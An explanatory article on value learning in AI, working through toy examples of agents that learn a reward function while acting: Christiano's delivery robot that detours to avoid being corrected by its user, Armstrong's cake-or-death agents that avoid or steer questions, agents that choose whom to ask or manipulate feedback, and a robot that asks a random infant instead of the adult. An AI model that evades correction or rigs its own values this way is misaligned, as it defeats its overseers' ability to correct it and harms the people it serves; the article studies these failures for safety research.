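# The infant problem in value learning: asking people what they want versus watching them

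## How a machine can learn what people want, by watching or by asking

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with machines whose objective nobody has fully written down. The machine starts with several candidate objectives and uses evidence about people to work out which one fits. It can get this evidence by watching people act or by asking them questions. Asking is an action the machine takes, so a machine that asks partly chooses its own evidence, including who supplies it.

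### Why not write the objective down?

Machines need to learn what people want mostly because people are bad at specifying it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine's workings, we need to be certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the warning and follows it with the textbook case of a vacuum robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. The robot can earn the most reward by cleaning up some dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

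Designers usually respond by patching. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe how the designer picks a simple score that seems to match the user's goals, the machine finds some unintended behaviour that scores well, and the designer adds a requirement and tries again. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a reason to hope that learning from data would work better. Small errors in a hand-written specification can have bad results, whereas machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses down to the correct one. Learning can still make use of a hand-written score, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat as one more piece of evidence about what the designer wanted.

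### The parts of the problem

A domestic robot can cook pizzas or wash mud off the floor, but its owner has not yet told it which job to do. Stuart Armstrong's *Reward function learning* (2018) bases its examples on a robot like this.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each course of events a number for how good it is. The robot is trying to learn which of two reward functions is right. R-cook gives 1 to an afternoon that ends with a cooked pizza and 0 to any other, and R-wash does the same for a clean floor.

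A *history* is the sequence of the robot's actions and observations so far. For example, it rolled into the kitchen, saw two raw pizzas, rolled into the hall, and saw mud. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing its next action, given the history. Part of a policy might be "If you see mud and haven't heard from the owner, go and find the owner."

The owner's wishes today are part of the *hidden state*, the facts about the world that the robot's sensors do not show it directly. Having a hidden state is called *partial observability*. In most rooms the robot sees pizzas and mud but no evidence of what the owner wants. It can find that out only in the room where the owner sits.

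A *learning process*, which Armstrong writes as ρ (rho), is the rule that turns a history into probabilities over reward functions. Someone has to design this rule, and the definition covers both sensible and silly ways of weighing evidence.

### Updating on evidence

The standard sensible rule is Bayesian updating. Suppose the robot starts with probability 0.75 on R-cook and 0.25 on R-wash. The owner comes in with time either to start a pizza or to fetch the mop, and the robot watches which one the owner does.

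To learn anything from the choice, the robot needs a *human model*, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person says or does. Jeon and colleagues use the most common one, which treats people as *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with a parameter β for how reliably. The probability that a person with reward function R picks option c is

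P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. Here the better option is worth 1 and the other 0. With β at about 1.1, the owner picks the better one three times in four.

The owner starts a pizza. That had probability 0.75 if R-cook is right and 0.25 if R-wash is, so the new probability of R-cook is

(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9.

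If the owner had fetched the mop, the same calculation would have given 0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.5. A larger β would have moved the robot's estimate further in both cases. At β = 0 the owner chooses at random, so the robot's estimate stays at 0.75 whatever it sees.

Updates of this kind obey a law called *conservation of expected evidence*, under which today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. The robot expects to see the pizza with probability 0.625 and the mop with probability 0.375, so the average is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75, which is its starting probability. The evidence can change the robot's probability a lot, but the robot can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because then it should already have adjusted it.

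The law only relates the robot's current probability to the robot's own forecasts, so it would still hold if the owner were actually choosing at random and the robot had β wrong.

A machine that sets its own objective does violate the law. In *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong imagines a coin that somebody has tossed and left out of sight, with one reward function for heads and another for tails. If the agent looks at the coin, its probability of heads goes to 1 or 0 with even odds, so the average is still one half, as it would be if the agent didn't look. But if the agent turns the coin to heads, the probability moves predictably from one half to 1 without the agent learning anything.

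### Watching

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It is the reverse of planning, which starts from a reward function and produces actions. Classic IRL assumes that the person being observed acts optimally, or nearly so.

A robot can also learn from the effects that people's behaviour leaves behind. Jeon and colleagues point out that if shoes are in a neat row by the front door, someone put them there, so their position alone is evidence about what the household likes.

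Two difficulties came up early. The first is that a robot can adopt a person's goals as its own. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers a reward function and naively optimises it, so it washes its own face and then tries to drink coffee. The easy fix is to give the robot the fixed goal of raising the person's reward, so that it makes the coffee while the person is still washing.

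The second, deeper problem is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes people behave as if nobody were watching, and someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, while the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. None of this fits the standard IRL set-up. Another problem is that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

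### Asking

A *query* is an action an agent takes to get a person to state or reveal a preference. It need not involve words. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm learning to put away dishes. The robot shows its user two ways of doing the job, perhaps carrying the plates low over the table or carrying them high, and the user picks a favourite. The robot then updates its probabilities for how much the user cares about height and stacking.

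Asking can be useful even when the user could demonstrate, partly because demonstrating is hard. Guiding a robot arm with many joints takes coordination that people may not have. What people do can also differ from what they want done for them. Habibian and colleagues cite findings that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves, so a car that learned only from its owner's driving would be less cautious than the owner wants.

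A comparison carries less information than a good demonstration. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, only one of which crosses the rug, the robot learns whether walking on the rug is good or bad, but not whether reaching the goal matters. It can learn both from a demonstration, because the person could have taken any path and chose this one. But with a demonstration the robot has to guess which paths the person was choosing among, whereas in a comparison it knows both options. If it guesses wrong, it draws the wrong conclusion.

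Corrections lie somewhere between watching and asking. When a person pushes the robot's arm aside or switches the robot off, Jeon and colleagues treat this too as a choice. They reason that the person could have left the robot alone, so whatever it was about to do must have looked worse than the alternative. A correction differs from a query in that the person starts it, but a robot that begins a job partly to see whether anyone objects is, in effect, asking a question.

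### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). At each step, both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a-human, a-robot; θ), where s is the state and θ (theta) represents the person's preferences. The person observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over θ, which it updates as it sees what the person does.

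The robot learns and the person teaches without being told to, because both do better when the robot knows more about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can first make two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot started with every θ equally likely and treats this as the work of a lone expert, its average estimate of θ becomes 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 in their own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. A robot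 that only watches, assuming the person is working alone, misses this because making one of each makes sense only as a message to the robot.

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a building task based on Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goal structures, where earlier work had fewer than 20. The assistant sees what the human builds but not the plan. When it made a house's walls too tall and the human broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. In simulation, a model of a human builder working alone took about 200 placing and breaking actions and finished 71% of the structure; with the assistant, it took 158 and finished 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance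 Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly.

All of this depends on the model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues say that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real people.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

A designer can separate learning what people want from acting on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat assistants, roughly does this. People rate or compare responses, a program fits a reward function to their judgements, and the assistant then trains to score well on it. The separation is imperfect because, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, annotators can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, which rewards deception. Still, if all the data are collected before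 optimisation starts, the finished assistant cannot go back and collect different data.

An assistance game has no such break, and neither do many real systems. Hadfield-Menell remarked to Filan that only academics collect their data, "hit stop" and run a test; in practice data keep arriving and engineers keep adjusting. Armstrong and colleagues study the pure case, an agent with one life, which learns its reward function and optimises for it at the same time. The human's feedback then becomes a target of optimisation. One can see why from what such an agent maximises:

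Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

The first sum runs over complete histories h, the second runs over reward functions R, and π is the policy. The history appears in both of the last two factors, so it determines how much work gets done and, through ρ, which reward function is used to score that work. A query is part of the history like any other action, so the agent weighs it by its effect on both.

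Often that is what a designer would want. If the right job is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the robot with probability 0.75 on R-cook expects 0.75 from cooking without asking. If it first asks an owner who always answers correctly, it expects 1 minus the penalty for the trip, so it should ask whenever the penalty is below 0.25. If the owner is right only three times in four, the answer "wash" would lower the robot's probability on R-cook to 0.5, and cooking would still be as good as washing. The answer cannot improve the robot's decision, so the robot should not spend even one step getting it.

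In that calculation, the robot gives something up to get a reliable answer because its learning process takes reliability into account. Armstrong's 2018 post describes a robot whose learning process ignores reliability. The robot can ask either an adult or a nearer infant who answers at random. Under its learning rule, the best policy is to ask the infant and do what the infant says, even though the rule obeys conservation of expected evidence. A commenter on the post called this "the infant problem", which is a convenient name but not an established term.

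## How a learner can avoid feedback or steer it

Researchers had already described two cruder failures than a robot asking an infant for feedback. In one, a machine avoids the people who could correct it. In the other, it influences whatever determines its goal so that the goal becomes easy to satisfy. Both can happen when a machine acts on its goal while still learning it, and in both cases the design mistake is small enough to miss.

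### Paying to avoid the user

In an essay on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano imagines a robot that has to deliver an item from a store to the user's home or office. Based on the evidence so far, it assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40% to the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch, so the user can see the robot and tell it if it is going the wrong way.

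The robot follows a basic version of inverse reinforcement learning. It finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and takes the action that scores highest under that function. The current best guess is "home", so the robot scores every plan by whether the item ends up at home. A route that avoids the restaurant scores 1. On the route past the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user sends the robot to the office. An office delivery is worth 0 under the "home" function, so that route scores 0.6. The robot would take a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to keep out of the user's sight.

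Now suppose the robot has the fixed goal of delivering wherever the user wants. If it avoids the restaurant and goes to the house, it is right 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.6. If it passes the restaurant, its expected reward is 1. This robot would give up as much as 0.4 in reward to *meet* the user. Both robots have the same beliefs about the user and predict the same conversation. They differ only in the reward function they use to judge a delivery made after the conversation.

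Christiano's basic algorithm has a variant that maximises a weighted sum of the candidate reward functions instead of the single best one. This makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose that under today's weights a home delivery is worth 0.6 and an office delivery 0.4. Avoiding the user gives 0.6, while meeting the user gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the robot would still take a detour that loses up to 0.08 to avoid the user. At even odds, meeting the user loses nothing, but the robot also gains nothing by asking. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* shows this with a drone that brings someone a sandwich and can find out, for a small penalty, whether that person is at home or at work. Both addresses are worth a half under the drone's current weights, so it sees no benefit in finding out.

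Some obvious patches don't work either. A robot that ignores feedback keeps heading for the house however much the user protests, and if the user might switch it off, it has a reason to take the detour again. A robot that fails to foresee that its goal may change has no reason to hide, but Christiano says it is easy to construct cases where it goes round in circles forever. The designer also hoped the robot would seek the user's opinion, which this robot never does.

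### Two ways to fix the delivery robot

Christiano knows of two repairs, and thinks both are viable and at least one is necessary. The first is to let the robot learn *preferences about process*. If asked whether the robot should dodge them to escape correction, the user would obviously say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns about addresses. The robot is then learning more than what the user values, since the user doesn't fundamentally care about the robot's procedures. What it learns works more like a set of robust instructions. Christiano puts agents that imitate the user in this category, along with approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action the user would approve of most. An approval-directed agent may still gather information, because a sensible user would approve of that.

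The other repair keeps the goal constant but defines it indirectly. The designer chooses a joint probability distribution over what the robot will observe and what the user wants. Any value-learning system already contains such a distribution, at least implicitly. The robot then maximises the user's reward function as estimated from *all* its observations, including future ones. Including future observations keeps the robot's goal the same while its factual beliefs change, so it has the same kind of reason to drive past the restaurant as to check whether a road is open. If the estimate used only past observations, the definition would reduce to the basic algorithm.

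Christiano takes this second idea from Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 described an agent called a *value learner*. It maximises the sum already given for an agent that learns and acts at the same time. To score a complete history, it weights each reward function (Dewey calls them utility functions) by how probable that function would be if the history happened. The delivery robot mistakenly used today's probabilities instead.

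Christiano finds Dewey's approach more intuitively attractive and fairly easy to build in simple domains. In general, though, a robot cannot compute the exact probabilities, and the designer must also decide how to combine conflicting preferences. Preferences about process look more ad hoc but suit machines with limited memory and approximate reasoning. *Value learners & wireheading* shows how approximation can go wrong. An agent that looks only N steps ahead has an incentive to modify itself so that at the next step it looks N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, because its current plan counts only what happens before the original horizon.

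The same post also notes that the inner sum in Dewey's formula, Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), assigns one number to each complete history, so it is itself a reward function. An agent that maximises it has a single fixed goal, and the learning rule ρ is part of that goal. If some action makes ρ favour a reward function that is easy to satisfy, the agent scores more by taking it. Dewey's formula stops the delivery robot from avoiding its user, but whether the robot then tries to steer the answer depends on ρ.

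### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong worked through both failures in a 2012 post called *Cake, or death!*, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is unsure whether its job is to give people cake or to kill them, and assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Under one utility function each cake is worth 1, and under the other each death is worth 1. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which utility function is correct. Asking loses no utility, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

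The *naive* problem comes from scoring future actions with current values. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will make one cake, which it currently values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, the agent will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. In a comment thread headed *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, Armstrong identified Christiano's delivery robot as another case of this. The same cure applies, which is to score each outcome by the values the agent will hold in that outcome. Asking about cake or death is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, more than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent asks.

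That agent still has what Armstrong calls the *sophisticated* problem. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer, if asked, will say "cake". If it asks, the result is certain to be one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its probabilities stay at one half each and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so again it doesn't ask. Its learning rule gives weight to an answer it has received but none to an answer it can predict, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If the choice were instead between three cakes and one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not hearing it 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 to get somebody to say the word.

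A commenter on the 2012 post asked why an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" doesn't already know that it is in the world where cake is right. The reply was that, by Armstrong's definition, an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, separate from the two where the programmer answers, in which nobody has said anything. The commenter usually thought of a world as fixing what would happen under each possible action, and noted that the problem seems to go away on that reading. So the problem comes from a rule that bases what is right on the answer actually given instead of on some fact that the answer reveals.

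The delivery robot can have this problem too, even after the repair. In the comment thread, Armstrong supposes that going to the office takes more energy, and that the robot's goal is "home" if the human says "home" when asked. If the extra energy reduces the reward by 0.1, an honest conversation is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 to the robot, and a conversation in which it forces the human to say "home" is worth 1, so the robot would give up as much as 0.04 to force the answer. Christiano replied that anyone who wrote this model down formally would see how strange it was and would choose a more natural one, in which the user's words depend on preferences the user already has.

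Armstrong's proposed safeguard carries conservation of expected evidence over from facts to values. Write C(u) for "u is the correct utility function". For every u and every action a, the rule must satisfy

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

The agent that can predict its programmer violates this condition, which Armstrong (2015) calls "conservation of expected ethics" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Its expected probability for cake is 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. Under a rule that satisfied the condition, the probability would already have moved to 1 when the agent worked out what the programmer would say, so the agent would gain nothing by staying silent.

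The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of an easy option or one of a hard option. It does not yet know whether cake or death is the easy one, but it will find out before it has to choose. If cake and death are equally likely to be the right option, it expects to make three of whichever is easy, for an average value of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to reveal that the right option is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will make a single item, worth 1, so it does better by not listening. The average probability that cake is right is one half either way, because the example treats cake and death alike. But listening lowers the probability that cake is right, given that cake is easy, from one half to 0.

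Armstrong had worked out a version of this in a 2014 post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, in which the agent may or may not overhear the remark. The 2015 paper's answer is to demand the same balance conditional on any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

An agent that meets this condition and knows what it would overhear must already believe that the hard option is right, so it no longer gains anything by not listening. But Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

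### Motivated value selection

In *motivated value selection*, the 2015 paper's term for what these agents do, an agent's present values partly determine its future values because the agent manipulates the evidence. Starting the agent with no values would not help, because it would then have no reason to do anything, including learn.

A capable agent could steer feedback in many ways. Armstrong suggests that it could choose which people to ask which questions, or wait to ask until they were tired. It could phrase questions ambiguously, or choose between two versions of a dilemma that are formally alike but get different reactions, such as pulling a lever to divert a train and pushing someone in front of it. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the feedback channel and supply the answers itself. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick check for a design that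 learns from people: would the machine raise its expected score by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains? If so, the design has a problem, even if the machine's only job is to flag handwritten nines.

An agent can also steer feedback without a button, by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong's *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) describes 100 people called Happy Harry, who all answer "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who answers "death". Deaths are easier to produce than cakes. If one answer is enough to settle the question, and the agent can again produce either three deaths or one cake, then asking Gertrude is worth 3 and asking a Harry is worth 1. Making the agent question someone at random would work for a while, but Armstrong also lets it create the next 1,000 people, in any mix of Harrys and Gertrudes, before it asks. If it makes all of them Gertrudes, a random choice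 from the resulting 1,101 people gives "death" about 91% of the time.

Since nobody knew how to build a learner that met the strict condition, the 2015 paper also offers a cheaper design that makes the agent *indifferent* to having its values changed. When a signal switches the agent from utility function u to utility function v, its total becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under the new values, and the third adds what it would have expected to gain under the old ones. The signal passes through a random gate that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, which gives "no switch" a meaning. For the delivery robot, a redirection to the office would be worth 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as an undisturbed trip home, so the robot would no longer give up reward to avoid the restaurant.

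An indifferent agent would have no reason to visit the restaurant either. Indifference removes its reason to resist learning but doesn't give it a reason to learn. Armstrong says that adding one would upset the balance, though the designer could estimate by how much. The agent would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It might let its updating machinery decay, or build helpers that lack it.

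### A robot with levers

Armstrong's 2018 posts set the steering problem in a world small enough to calculate the value of every plan. The domestic robot from the earlier examples starts in the centre of a six-square map. The room to the north has two uncooked pizzas, and the room to the south has a splatter of mud. The room one step west has a lever marked "wash", and the room two steps east, past an empty square, has a lever marked "cook".

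The robot moves one square per turn. Entering the pizza room cooks both pizzas, and entering the mud room cleans the floor. Walking into a wall switches the robot off and ends the episode. R-cook gives 1/2 for each cooked pizza, and R-wash gives 1/2 for the clean floor. Both subtract 1/20 for every turn the robot is still active.

Entering a lever room makes the function on its lever the correct reward function, and a later visit overrides an earlier one. If the robot has visited neither room, each function has probability one half. The robot follows Dewey's formula, so it scores its whole history by the reward function it ends up with. These are the scores for several plans.

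| Plan | Active turns | Learner's own score | Under R-cook | Under R-wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, stop | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Cook, pull "cook" lever, stop | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Pull "cook" lever, cook, stop | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Cook, wash, stop | 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Wash, pull "wash" lever, stop | 3 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

The learner cooks, walks to the "cook" lever, and then stops, for a score of 0.80. The pizzas are already done by then, and the last three turns only make them count for 1 instead of an expected 1/2. Stopping right after cooking would have scored higher under every reward function the learner is meant to be learning (0.95 against 0.80 under R-cook, and −0.05 against −0.20 under R-wash).

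A commenter on Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (2018) gave a more disturbing example of this kind of result. An agent must choose between giving someone heroin and asking them first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is worth 2 more than giving whichever conclusion it reaches. But the agent compares the 5 it would get by giving with the 1 it would get by asking, so it gives the heroin.

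This is a fault only if the chosen plan is worse in every case, not just on average. Suppose a robot first finds out which of two equally likely reward functions is correct, then does something that adds 1 under the correct function and subtracts 2 under the other. Scored by either function alone, this plan averages −0.5 across the two possibilities, while doing nothing scores 0. The plan is still good, because it always gains 1 under the correct function. Armstrong makes this distinction in his post so that the objection doesn't also rule out ordinary learning.

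The commenter wondered whether the agent could act on its current estimate of the reward function and update only after seeing the result. Armstrong answered that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has done. The robot's world shows a further difficulty if the "cook" lever is moved into the pizza room and the "wash" lever into the mud room. At the start, with even odds, the best plan is to do both jobs, which is worth 0.60. But entering the pizza room sets the reward function to R-cook, after which the robot sees no point in washing and stops. By its original estimate, that outcome is worth only 0.45, so the robot has a reason at the start to restrict what it can choose one turn later.

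Other adjustments also cause problems. Suppose the levers are back in their own rooms and the robot counts only future rewards. It first plans to cook and then pull the "cook" lever. Once it has cooked and returned to the centre, the pizzas no longer count, so it loses its reason to pull that lever. One of the plans that now look best is to pull the "wash" lever and clean the floor, which gives it a total of 0.25 under its final reward function, R-wash. Suppose instead that the robot scores each moment by the reward function in force at that moment. It then pulls "cook", cooks, pulls "wash" and washes, collecting 1.05 over nine active turns. This robot has a consistent goal, but few people would call its behaviour learning.

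### Riggable and unriggable

The levers fail as a way of learning because the robot's route decides the result. If it always goes east, the final probability of R-cook is 1. If it always goes west, it is 0, and if it avoids both levers, one half. A learning process is *riggable* when the choice of policy can change the expected value of what the agent finally learns, and *unriggable* when no policy can. Armstrong and colleagues put this as a condition on the average reward function at the end. Starting from any partial history h, the quantity

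Σ P(h′ | h, π) · Σ P(R | h′, ρ) · R,

where h′ runs over the complete histories, must be the same for every policy π. Armstrong's earlier posts call the two kinds of process "biased" and "unbiased".

A process can be riggable without having anything as obvious as a lever. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child can therefore decide which career counts as the right one by choosing which parent to ask. They also describe an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password but has an incentive to reveal it, because the algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user types the correct password.

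A learning process can satisfy conservation of expected evidence and still be rigged. For example, ρ could depend on the robot's policy as well as its history, so that a robot whose policy is to visit the "cook" lever gives R-cook a probability of 1 before it sets off. That probability then never moves in a predictable direction, so conservation holds at every step, but the robot still chooses its own reward function by choosing its policy. Armstrong's 2018 definition of an unriggable process therefore requires both that the updating be Bayesian and that ρ not depend on the policy.

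The robot's learning process becomes unriggable if the levers are replaced by its owner, who sits in the easternmost room and has already decided which job the robot should do, with even odds for each. The robot follows the answer the owner gives the first time it enters. If it visits the owner, the probability of R-cook ends at 1 or 0, equally often, and if it stays away, the probability remains at one half. The average probability is therefore one half for every route, so the robot can't make cooking the right job by walking east. The process would also pass this test if an infant in that room answered at random.

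## The robot that asks an infant instead of an adult

Armstrong's example puts both people in the house. The adult sits where the owner sat, two squares east of the robot's starting point, and an infant sits one square to the west. The pizzas are still to the north and the mud to the south. Each person says "cook" or "wash" when the robot comes in. The adult says what they want, while the infant answers at random.

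*Reward function learning* makes both answers part of the hidden state, fixed before the robot moves. There are four possible worlds, each with probability 1/4: both people would say "cook", both would say "wash", or they would disagree in one of two ways. The infant's answer is random but already settled, and the robot can learn it only by going west.

The robot's learning process is simple. It adopts the first answer it hears and then stops updating, so the probability of R-cook is

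- 1 if the first answer in the history is "cook",
- 0 if the first answer in the history is "wash",
- 1/2 if the history contains no answer.

### Why this rule counts as unriggable

This rule meets both of Armstrong's conditions for an unriggable process. It does not depend on the robot's policy, because a robot that went west on purpose and one that went there by accident draw the same conclusion from the same answer.

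It also conserves expected evidence. The adult says "cook" in two of the four worlds, and so does the infant. Whichever room the robot enters first, the probability of R-cook goes from 1/2 to 1 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1/2. The probability doesn't change after the first answer, and it stays at 1/2 if the robot visits nobody.

The rule would fail if the robot kept updating. Suppose it adopted the latest answer, as it did with the levers. After the infant says "wash", R-cook has probability 0, but visiting the adult would raise that to 1/2 on average. The robot would also gain by visiting. If it can do only one job, washing straight away leaves it with a total of 0.35, while visiting the adult first leaves it with 0.65 if the adult says "cook" and 0.15 if the adult says "wash", an average of 0.40. So it would ask the adult whenever the infant said "wash" and never when the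 infant said "cook". Stopping at the first answer prevents this, but it also makes the robot's first choice of whom to ask final.

### Why the robot goes to the infant

As before, cooking both pizzas is worth 1 if R-cook is right, cleaning the floor is worth 1/2 if R-wash is right, and each active turn subtracts 1/20 from the total. Under a new rule, the episode ends once the robot has done one job.

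Asking the infant takes three turns: one to reach the infant, one to return to the centre and one to enter the room where the job is. The robot scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 if the infant says "cook" and 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 if the infant says "wash", so the plan is worth 0.6. Asking the adult takes five turns and gives a score of 0.75 or 0.25, so that plan is worth 0.5. Cooking without asking anyone is worth 0.45, as it was in the house with levers. To maximise its expected score, the robot should ask the infant and do what the infant says.

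| Plan | Active turns | Learner's own score | Scored by the adult's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash without asking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cook without asking | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ask the adult, then obey | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask the infant, then obey | 3 | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Do both jobs without asking (not allowed here) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row shows the reason for the one-job limit, which Armstrong's chore world does not have. Without the limit, the robot can cook and then wash for a score of 0.6, as in the house with levers, and asking the infant also scores 0.6. Changing the penalty per turn wouldn't break the tie, because both plans take three turns and the robot expects both to get the right job done.

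Doing both jobs is also worth 0.6 to the adult, which is more than the 0.5 from asking. So under the original rules, even a robot that cared only about the adult's wishes would have no reason to consult the adult. The post calls asking the infant the optimal policy, but under those rules it is only tied for best. The limit fixes the example without changing its point, and it fits the premise that the robot will specialise in one of the two jobs.

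### What the infant's advice costs the adult

Now score the infant-asker by what the adult wants. If both people would say "cook", the robot cooks and earns 0.85. If both would say "wash", it washes and earns 0.35. In the two worlds where they disagree, it does the wrong job and ends with −0.15. The average is

(0.85 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15) / 4 = 0.225.

That is half of what the robot would get by cooking without asking. Cooking is worth twice as much as washing, so a robot that has no information about the adult's wishes should always cook. The robot that asks the infant loses 0.125 on average by washing half the time, and another 0.10 by taking two extra turns.

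A smaller penalty for walking makes things worse for the adult. The infant is closer, so the robot still goes west even when the penalty per turn is almost zero. As the penalty shrinks, the robot's gain from asking the infant instead of the adult falls towards zero, while the adult's loss grows from 0.275 towards 0.375. The robot still makes this trade because its learning process doesn't count the adult's loss.

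How bad the choice is depends on how often the infant agrees with the adult. If the infant agrees with probability q, whichever job the adult wants, then obeying the infant is worth 0.75q − 0.15 to the adult. With random answers, q is 1/2 and the value is 0.225. At q = 0.8 the value matches that of cooking without asking. Above about 0.87 it beats walking to the adult, so a child who nearly always knew what the parent wanted would be the right person to ask. The learner scores the plan at 0.6 for every value of q, because its rule doesn't include q.

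Nothing else in the robot's model identifies the infant as a bad source either. The model gives the adult and the infant the same even chance of saying "cook" or "wash". A Bayesian robot with a human model could treat the infant as a teacher with β = 0 and ignore the answer, but this robot has no human model. The labels "adult" and "infant" are for the reader and aren't part of the robot's model. If the two people swapped places, the same rule would send the robot to the adult, and anyone testing it in that house would think it worked.

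### The same result with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues ran a version of the example as an experiment, using their story about a child choosing a career. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north, worth 10 if banking is the right career, and a stethoscope lies to the south, worth 1 if medicine is. Each turn costs 0.1, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either object, which enforces the one-job limit. Without that limit, collecting both would tie with asking the father here as well, at 5.2. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other.

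The agent learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps updating its estimate of each action's value in each situation. Across 1,000 runs, it slowly learned to ask the father. By the agent's own score, asking the father is worth 5.2, the average of 9.7 and 0.7, while asking the mother is worth 5.0. The experimenters had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. Judged by her answer, the agent ends with −0.3 whenever the parents disagree, and its average falls to 2.45. It would have averaged 4.9 by taking the money without asking anybody.

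This version involves no infant, and the father is as competent as the mother. The problem can arise whenever two people may disagree, one is easier to reach, and the robot accepts whichever answer comes first.

### What happens when the robot knows an answer in advance

The infant rule is unriggable only while the robot can't predict the adult's answer any better than the infant's. Suppose the robot already knows that the adult wants cooking, perhaps because the adult has pizza every Friday, while the infant's answer is still a coin toss. R-cook then has probability 1 if the robot asks the adult and 1/2 if it asks the infant, so the robot can change the probability by choosing whom to ask.

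A starting value of 1/2 will predictably rise to 1 when the robot asks the adult, and a starting value of 1 will fall to 1/2 on average when it asks the infant. Conservation requires the value to start at 1 if the robot asks the adult and at 1/2 if it asks the infant, so no single starting value works for both. The rule for handling answers is the same as before, but the robot's new knowledge has made that rule riggable.

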